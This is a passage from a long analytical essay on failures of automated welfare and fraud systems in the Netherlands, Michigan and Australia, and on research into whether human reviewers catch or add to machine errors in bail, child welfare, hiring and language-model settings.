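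The office conducted this study itself, although two outside professors checked it, and the investigators did not judge whether individual decisions were right. Still, the near-identical numbers suggest that the strict rule caused most of the harm once an official was handling a file. Only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected are recognised victims, so many victims must have come to the office's attention in other ways.

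The model still caused harm, because it sent people to those desks partly because of their nationality. A mother with a missing receipt was safe only until someone checked her file. The office also kept a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters, who could not find out why they were on it or defend themselves. Being on it raised a parent's risk score, according to a press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

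### Courts that agreed with the benefits office

Dutch rules required the office to ask parents for missing information, send a reminder and wait for the deadline to pass before stopping a benefit. In the study's childcare sample, 221 of the parents selected by the model did not fully answer the first letter, and the office sent only 71 of them a reminder. In the comparison group, it reminded 14 of 197. In some cases, it stopped the benefit on the same day it sent the reminder.

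Parents could object to the office and then go to court. The model's 93,000 selections led to about 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. There was roughly one objection for every sixteen benefits that officials reduced or stopped. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that Amnesty attributed the low chance of redress partly to "bureaucratic and opaque" procedures.

Better letters would have brought more parents to court, but would not have helped them win. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading. In an effective remedy, the European Court of Human Rights looks for a lawyer, a complete file and an independent judge who examines the merits. The mother with the missing receipt could have had all three and still have owed €9,000.

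In October 2019 the judges read the statute proportionately without waiting for parliament to change it, which weakens any defence that their earlier rulings simply applied it as written. The Council of State later reviewed its own conduct. The head of the data protection authority described the Council's earlier rulings as "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). In February 2024 a parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of the state, including members of parliament who had demanded a tough approach to fraud.

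Compensation began in 2020, and the government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. It has not finished compensating them, and BTW Media cautions that official claims of completion do not prove that every family has received full redress. A payment also cannot easily make up for years of debt. In December 2024, Dienst Toeslagen still left open whether people should receive anything for being selected by the model.

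### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its computer system, MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared benefit claims with employers' records. Until August 2015, it could find a person guilty of fraud and set a penalty without any official's involvement.

One of its methods resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over 13 weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in five weeks, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the averaging made it look as if he had earned $500 every week and hidden eight weeks of work.

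In December 2016 the state disclosed that 93 per cent of the automatic fraud findings it had reviewed so far were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. That figure is still the one people usually quote, but it came from a partial review. The final results, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), were somewhat lower:

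| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Some people still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The agency explained that in most cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The fraud accusation that justified the penalty was still wrong.

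Investigators may have prevented some false findings, but the two rates don't prove it, because the agency may have referred the more suspicious cases to them. The investigators' rate of 44 per cent is alarming in any case. When the agency was about halfway through reviewing these findings, 72 per cent of the reversals came from averaged wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaging was agency practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator who followed that practice would have confirmed the error.

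### Notices in an account nobody opened

Claimants in Michigan had 30 days to ask for a hearing before an independent judge. Teddy Broe, who had stopped claiming benefits in 2013, missed the deadline because the agency sent its notices to his online account, which he no longer used. The agency demanded more than $8,000 and seized his tax refunds in May 2015. It first rejected his appeal as too late, then reconsidered and cleared him that November.

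Grant Bauserman met every deadline. The agency accused him in December 2014 and demanded $19,910, and he protested through its website. The hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before properly examining his evidence. In September the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes both men's cases.

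Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from this period, about 7 per cent of the total. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a state audit's finding that judges had upheld the accusation in just 8 per cent of appeals. People who appeal are not a random sample, but an authority that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to review the cases nobody appealed. Michigan reviewed them only after it had switched off the automatic findings.

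The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency's review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million and that state law now requires a human to verify fraud findings. Bauserman also sought damages in a class action brought in September 2015. The state replied that the law already provided other remedies. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. Two dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test, which allows damages in some cases, and found that this case did not meet it.

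The parties settled for $20 million that October, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). But claimants had only six months after the first seizure to act. The class therefore excluded anyone from whom the state had first collected money before 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). The excluded people, who had suffered longest, could get a refund but no share of the damages.

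### What the three failures had in common

| | Australia | Netherlands | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A discrepancy to explain, sometimes years old | Few reminders, and a secret blacklist | Messages in disused online accounts |
| Burden of proof | Old payslips | Proof of the parent's whole share | An answer to questions that did not explain the suspicion |
| Deference | Some tribunal members accepted averaging | The highest administrative court upheld the strict reading | Investigators confirmed findings based on averaged wages |
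| Lost cases | 431 decisions questioning averaging | About two in three objections succeeded in a sample of childcare files | Judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings appealed |

Poor notice does more harm when the burden of proof is also reversed. In all three places, an authority that received no answer could decide against the person, so failing to read a letter had the same result as confessing. The authority also saved the cost of investigating. If officials had needed a payslip or an employer's statement before demanding money, a lost letter would have done much less harm.

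Judicial deference mattered most in the Netherlands. In Australia most tribunal decisions on averaging went against the department, and in Michigan the judges hardly deferred, so greater judicial independence would have changed little there. The problem was that the agencies had no duty to apply a ruling against them to people who had not appealed.

The technology was mostly simple. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, which the Council of Europe's AI treaty probably wouldn't cover because people wrote the rule. The Dutch model was a basic scoring system whose selections always went to staff. A law that applied only to sophisticated AI would not have covered much of what went wrong.

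Better review of each output would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. In Australia it would have prevented many false debts, since an officer who phoned the café could have learned when the student worked there. But the government introduced Robodebt largely to do without such officers, and the expected savings depended on it. In Michigan, reviewers would also have needed permission to disregard the agency's method. In the Netherlands, even an excellent reviewer would have demanded the €9,000 when applying the law as the highest court then interpreted it. The errors were mostly faulty or unlawful rules, which a caseworker cannot correct from a single file, so people had to challenge the rules themselves, as with SyRI.

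Australia has since replaced its tribunal. The new one, which opened in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. In a new dispute in August 2024, the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by another method of dividing wages between fortnights. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted that on 23 October the department announced, publicly this time, that it would review these debts according to its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's.

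## How often do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The rate depends on the task, the reviewer and what the reviewer can check. The official who confirmed forty suspensions in a morning caught none of the mistakes on his list. Child welfare workers in Pennsylvania noticed many faulty scores, but most bail judges in one American city made worse decisions when they departed from a risk score. Reviewers can also overturn correct outputs, so counting the mistakes they catch is not enough to judge how well they perform.

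### When a second look adds mistakes

Suppose a machine is right with probability p. A reviewer overturns a share d of its wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones. Her review reduces the number of mistakes only if

(1 − p)d > pf

The left side is the share of all outputs that she corrects, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

If a program is right 95 per cent of the time, 500 of every 10,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who overturns 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and 3 per cent of the right ones would correct 200 mistakes but introduce 285 new ones, raising the total from 500 to 585.

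If she handles only complaints, and 40 per cent of the contested outputs are wrong, then out of 10,000 she corrects 1,600 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) and wrongly changes 180 correct ones (0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018). Mistakes fall from 4,000 to 2,580. She catches the same share of mistakes as before, but there are many more to find. With these values of d and f, her review reduces mistakes whenever the machine is right less than about 93 per cent of the time. At least five in six of the software's matches in European passenger data were false, so even a mediocre reviewer would reduce mistakes there.

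Complaints have another advantage, which is that the person usually sends something new, as Joan Pellow did with the lease.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. If the 10,000 outputs are all suspensions, a reviewer who misses a mistake leaves an honest claimant without rent money, while one who wrongly lifts a suspension costs the city €600 a month. Anyone who thinks the first mistake is at least one and a half times as bad as the second should still want the reviewer who corrects 200 suspensions and wrongly lifts 285.

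Measuring p, d and f in a real office is hard because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. Researchers have used proxies, such as whether a released defendant was arrested again or what a program would have shown without a technical fault.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges have to release most defendants before trial while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. They see a risk score with a recommendation to release or detain, and often override the recommendation.

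A judge who releases few people will see little misconduct even if she chooses them badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 70 per cent with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, so the researchers estimated it from similar defendants whom other judges had released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

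The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 per cent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random when to override it.

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that it lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the unskilled ones to demographic factors such as race. The unskilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

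Misconduct is a fair standard for these judges because the law requires them to consider only that. It would be less fair in a court where judges must also decide what a person deserves.

### Judges with other aims, and judges who fear blame

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative sentence. Those who qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. So the scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less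 over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

Some of the overrides were probably deliberate. Young people reoffend more often and get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4.

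This leniency was a mistake if a sentence is meant only to prevent crime, but the judges were right to override the score if a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old. The value of f therefore depends on the purpose of the decision. In the courts where the scores had most influence, judges also showed leniency more often to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, which is much harder to defend.

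Kentucky's experience suggests another reason why people follow a score. Judges there already knew whether a program rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. According to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), 90 per cent of cases in the spring of 2011 had low or moderate ratings, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 per cent of those cases. In June 2011 a state law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

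In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared decisions on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. Near this boundary, the recommendation by itself raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright attributes the increase to judges' reduced liability, since a judge can now put part of the blame on the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime.

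The official in Pellow's case had a similar incentive to agree with the program. If he confirmed a suspension that turned out to be wrong, part of the blame would fall on the program, but if he lifted it and she turned out to be cheating, he alone would be blamed. He could therefore confirm a suspension even if he didn't believe the score behind it.

Kentucky's judges still often departed from the recommendation. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent. An earlier version of the bail study, Albright (2024), found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely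 to follow it.

A score's influence can depend on which judge hears the case. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time.

### Screeners who noticed faulty scores

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

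The program miscalculated some of its inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some workers saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors into families' cases on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what the workers had seen and decided.

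The workers noticed many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they called for an investigation in almost 60 per cent of the cases whose correct score was higher, and in about 30 per cent of the others. The later home visits supported their judgment. Among the investigated families in this range, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15 per cent of the rest.

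They did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that it marked as mandatory only because of the fault. Some investigations of the wrongly marked cases may have been right, since a call can be alarming even when the family's records are not.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the calls themselves and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the program had read them as zeros. They had also screened calls for years without a score. It is unclear whether people hired after 2016 would have noticed as much.

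The program gave no reasons for its scores. Workers might have noticed the zeros if they had seen a list of its inputs, but they might also have decided they didn't need to open the records.

The register itself was wrong in Pellow's case, so opening the records would not have helped the official, and he would have had to phone her.

### Automation bias, aversion and selective adherence

People with automation bias act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems that it did not flag. People with algorithm aversion do the opposite and reject a system's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. In their survey of earlier research, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing an illness or a fault in a cockpit. Researchers have found aversion mostly where people predict human behaviour, which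 is closer to what a benefits office does.

Reviewers may also follow advice only when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. In a set of Dutch experiments, participants received predictions about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, but they were more inclined to believe a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later experiment with civil servants, conducted shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this pattern. The scandal may have made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

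The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals can prevent a program from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people act as applicants. To simulate a job, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate a loan, they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained programs to predict how well an applicant would do. The "fair" programs ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

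In 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose between applicants in twelve pairs, either alone or with a generic or fair program. The researchers warned those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed it just as often as others followed the fair program. Participants without a program favoured women, those with the generic program favoured men, and those with the fair program showed no clear preference. The fair program did not remove the bias over nationality.

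Even when the program clearly favoured one applicant, the participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, so most would have earned more by always following the program. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they saw algorithm aversion and not automation bias. Although the professionals did not follow the programs often enough to benefit from their accuracy, they still adopted the bias.

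This experiment provides only limited support for the idea that people use a program to justify their prejudices. Participants' own preferences affected their choices to the same extent with or without a program.

The experiment was also a rather weak test of the warning, because participants earned money for picking strong performers and lost nothing by discriminating. A bank that rejects women because of their sex can be taken to court. But in follow-up interviews, professionals put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, so a bank could not count on them to challenge a profitable bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

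### Are people and machines better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

This is a demanding comparison. Suppose a program gets 90 per cent of claims right, officials working alone get 80 per cent right, and officials who see the program's output get 87 per cent right. The combination counts as a loss because it is less accurate than the program alone, even though the officials have improved by seven percentage points. A city that would never let the program decide alone should care more about that improvement.

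The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content, such as writing, tended to show gains. People and AI together also did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. This is partly because a more accurate machine leaves a reviewer fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to overturn by mistake.

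Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their average is based on older systems and is weak evidence about people who check a current language model.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more favourable result from an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups of medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

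The members of these groups diagnosed each case separately, and the researchers then combined their answers. But a reviewer who sees the program's answer first no longer has an independent opinion.

### Checking a language model's reasons

Unlike a risk score, which is only a number, a language model's answer can come with a persuasive explanation of why it is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help people spot wrong answers. The participants had finished secondary school and judged a model's answers to eight very hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

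Each of five groups, with 25 people in each, saw something different alongside the question. The published accuracy figures imply the following rates:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Reasons why the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
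| Reasons for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's full reasoning and one-sided reasons persuade people without informing them. The figures support only part of this. One-sided reasons raised the acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 5, so they helped people a little overall. Each percentage is based on only about a hundred judgments, and a gap of five or six points could easily be chance. The apparent benefit of showing reasons for and against could easily be chance too. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a thousand people before any office redesigns its screens.

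The table shows that people who cannot check an answer are poor reviewers. Even when given arguments on both sides, they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers and rejected about a third of the right ones. If they made mistakes at the same rates when reviewing a model that was right 95 per cent of the time, every group would overturn at least ten right answers for each wrong one it corrected. They would presumably reject fewer answers if they knew how good the model was, but they would probably also catch fewer mistakes.

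Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its correct and its incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when they saw sources, or saw inconsistencies in the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations can increase over-reliance in general, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task oneself.

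That condition matters for a benefits office. An official can make one phone call to check a model's output such as "the register lists a second adult, last updated in February". The statement "the overall pattern of the claim is consistent with undeclared cohabitation" sounds more expert but gives him nothing to check.

### Do warnings, time or training help?

Warnings have had mixed results. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made no visible difference. Bo and others, cited by Palod and colleagues, tried several ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. People relied less on wrong advice but did not get better at telling when to rely on the model. In the formula, a warning that makes reviewers generally suspicious raises both d and f. If the machine is accurate, even a small rise in f can cancel out the benefit of a higher d.

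Reviewers seem to miss more mistakes when they are short of time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

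Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises.

There is less evidence on training. The Allegheny workers had learned to screen calls without a score, which may have helped them, but there was no group of untrained workers to compare them with. There is also reason for caution, because the skilled and unskilled bail judges had similar years of experience. Experience may teach judges little if nobody tells them which of their decisions turned out badly. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

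### What a low override rate can hide

The override rate is the share of a machine's outputs that people change before the decision takes effect. An office can calculate it without knowing which outputs were wrong, so it is a popular measure of whether human review is real.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on a questionnaire. The profile determined what help they could get. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, the program put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that people in the third profile had less chance of getting help, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed there. Clerks could change a profile, but reportedly did so in fewer than 1 per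 cent of cases.

The job centres did not think the program was nearly always right. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of them called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, AlgorithmWatch notes. The rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, so even a conscientious clerk who disagreed with a profile may have had little choice but to accept it. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that collected statistics from 100 labour offices, wanted unemployed people to have a right to appeal against their profile. The government announced in 2019 that it would scrap the system.

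Even where officials are free to disagree, very different offices can have the same override rate:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers correct | 80 | 80 |
| Right outputs that reviewers spoil | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 40 | 1,940 |

An office with an excellent program and reviewers who catch 80 per cent of its mistakes can have the same override rate as an office with a poor program and reviewers who catch 4 per cent. A manager who saw only that rate could not tell the two offices apart.

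A high override rate does not prove that reviewers catch the machine's mistakes either. The skilled and unskilled bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, but the skilled ones reduced misconduct and the others increased it. If a city told its officials to reject at least one suspension in ten, they could meet the target by choosing files at random. The rate also does not show mistakes that both the reviewers and the machine make, as when Michigan's investigators confirmed fraud findings based on averaged wages.

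To tell the two offices apart, someone has to decide a sample of the reviewer-confirmed cases again without seeing the earlier result. Out of 200 confirmed outputs, a careful team would expect to find at most one mistake in office A and about 39 in office B.

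## Is a human reviewer still justified where the machine is more accurate?

When a machine is accurate enough, a mediocre reviewer introduces more errors than she corrects. Human review then needs a better justification than a general belief that people are more careful. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several, and two hypothetical cases help to test them.

Some decisions can be checked against a correct answer, but others may never be. If a teacher owes 20 per cent tax on whatever she earns above €12,000 and she earned €30,000, the correct bill is €3,600. Now suppose an Ethiopian man asks for asylum because, he says, police beat him after a protest in 2008. Newspapers date that protest to 2016, and he has no documents. Someone has to decide whether to believe him, and nobody may ever find out whether the decision was right.

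### How AI compares with judges and doctors

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A car passenger had suffered pain and disfigurement worth $750,000, and the only question was whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which did not. The case had eight versions with different facts and legal tests. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52 per cent of their cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no mistakes, but two weaker models were right only half the time. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they would probably do better in a real court.

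In an earlier experiment, 31 federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. They were more likely to rule for a defendant who had expressed regret, although his regret was legally irrelevant. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, ignored the regret and followed precedent, as law students had done.

In both experiments the facts were settled in advance, and no judge or model had to work out whether a witness was lying. The results are therefore better evidence about the teacher's tax than about the asylum claim. The same is true of a Stanford study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). That is impressive, but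 a tutor's wrong answer does less harm than a wrong decision that makes someone lose their home.

There is a similar gap in medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

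This weakens the objection that a machine can only process what is already on the form. A system that can choose which medical test to order next could presumably also ask Joan Pellow who lives in her flat. But examiners can score the system's diagnoses because they know the correct ones, and nobody has a list of the correct decisions for asylum claims. A patient can also refuse the treatment a program recommends, whereas Pellow could not refuse the suspension of her benefit. Much greater accuracy in diagnosis is a good reason to consult the system, but it does not settle who may impose a decision on someone against her will.

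### Unusual cases

A machine can be more accurate than people on average and still do badly on cases unlike those in its training data. A human reviewer would reduce mistakes if she recognised these cases and left the machine's decisions in ordinary cases unchanged.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that human reviewers leave ordinary cases alone, and cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. Huq expects appeals to go wrong too, because wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. A shorter article in the online magazine Psyche gives a hypothetical example in which wealthy parents object to low grades that their children deserved and persuade fallible reviewers to raise them.

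A human reviewer's advantage in recognising unusual cases is also less certain than it was in 2020. The Ethiopian calendar runs seven or eight years behind the Western one, so when the asylum seeker says 2008, he may well mean the year that newspapers call 2016. An official who does not know this could think he is lying, while a current language model very probably has this information.

A review can still add information that the program never had, such as Pellow's lease. Huq would rather correct the data for everyone, and warns that fixing single cases may delay that. But an office often learns of errors in its data from complaints, and Pellow needs her rent money before the registry has cleared its backlog. These are good reasons to review a case when there is new evidence, but not reasons to require a person to do it, since a program could read the teacher's payslip and recalculate her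 tax.

In asylum cases, it is unclear what "more accurate" would mean. A program trained on past decisions learns to predict what officials decided, including the effects of any prejudices they had. Even if it matches their decisions 95 per cent of the time, it may be poor at identifying who is telling the truth.

### Individual justice

Sometimes the machine has every fact right but the result still seems unjust, because nobody foresaw the situation when writing the rule. Suppose the teacher files her return a week late because her daughter was in intensive care, and the program adds a €200 penalty.

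Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide it. A statistical model generalises by design, so it can treat the teacher only as one of some group of late filers. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects to predictive algorithms in court because their authority comes from patterns in whole populations. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often leave out whatever is hard to quantify, which changes the nature of the decision.

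Huq answers that people generalise too. An official who believes the teacher probably does so because he has met other parents of sick children. An office can also give the program a hospital letter. If the law imposes a €200 penalty for every late return, without exception, the letter is irrelevant whoever reads it. Perhaps the teacher is really asking for mercy, but Huq points out that nobody has a right to mercy.

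The car accident shows how individual justice for one person can disadvantage others. Only 31 per cent of the judges applied the Kansas cap, although the law called for it in 46 per cent of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that judges may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. They also doubt that every departure was an error, because one of the two legal tests depended on which state had the "most significant relationship" to the case, which leaves some discretion. But without the cap, the driver would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself, and a different judge could award a third as much to another passenger with the same injuries. Binns recognises that individual justice is in tension with consistency, and adds that some people may get human judgment while others do not.

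Some inconsistency seems acceptable where legislators deliberately allow exceptions, for instance by letting officials waive a penalty "for good reason". It is less clear that only a human can make the exception. Like the judges, several of the other models in the experiment were reluctant to apply the cap, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were not. Software can therefore at least imitate leniency, and the better argument for a human may be that a person should be responsible for departing from the usual result.

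The argument matters a great deal for the asylum seeker, whose claim consists almost entirely of particulars, such as why he told nobody about the beating for two years. It has no bearing on the €3,600 itself.

### Dignity and being heard

Being heard may matter even to someone whose appeal fails. The argument is that a person should be able to explain herself to someone who knows what it means to be afraid or to lose a home, and that no program knows this.

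Huq questions whether people show more respect than machines do. A welfare claimant might find a program less humiliating than a powerful stranger who judges her in minutes, discusses her failings and perhaps dislikes her. Huq also complains that "dignity" is vague, citing a survey that found five different uses of the word in US Supreme Court opinions.

The official who confirmed forty suspensions in one morning did nothing for anyone's dignity, but that is mainly a reason to hold better hearings. Huq's comparison works for people who would rather not face a person, and not everyone would. One asylum seeker may prefer to type what the police did to him into a program because he is ashamed of it, while another may find that unbearable. Few people would want a meeting about a simple calculation, such as 20 per cent of €18,000. These differences support giving people the choice, as the Council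 of Europe's early drafts did where appropriate.

### What people find fair

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions about contesting algorithmic decisions, found that the submissions stressed the need for human review. Few considered whether complaint procedures designed to catch human errors would suit algorithms. The paper also suggests that the demand for human review may partly reflect distrust of algorithms, and that an automated review would probably attract the same criticisms as the automated decision.

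Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, theorised that people prefer human review because they want control over the process to improve their chances, and a human reviewer seems easier to influence. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them exert influence and make sure that the reviewer understood them.

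This preference deserves weight when the person wants to influence the reviewer with evidence, since reviews exist to consider it. Pellow, for example, wanted to show the complaints official a lease. The preference deserves less weight when someone hopes to succeed through charm or tears, because that would give them an advantage over people who are less charming or don't cry.

Machines may also be easier to influence than people believe. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of the legal arguments could sway every major AI model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. This is partly reassuring, since a good argument ought to sway a judge, and a person whose reasons can affect a machine's decision is heard in at least a limited sense. But it is a problem if two asylum seekers with the same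 history get different decisions because one has a better lawyer. Human judges presumably have this weakness too, so a fair comparison would measure it in both.

Perceptions of fairness may also depend on which human takes part. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines how the make-up of the decision-makers affects these perceptions, looking at qualities such as ability, benevolence and integrity. Adding a reviewer whom claimants consider incompetent or hostile is unlikely to make a decision seem much fairer to them.

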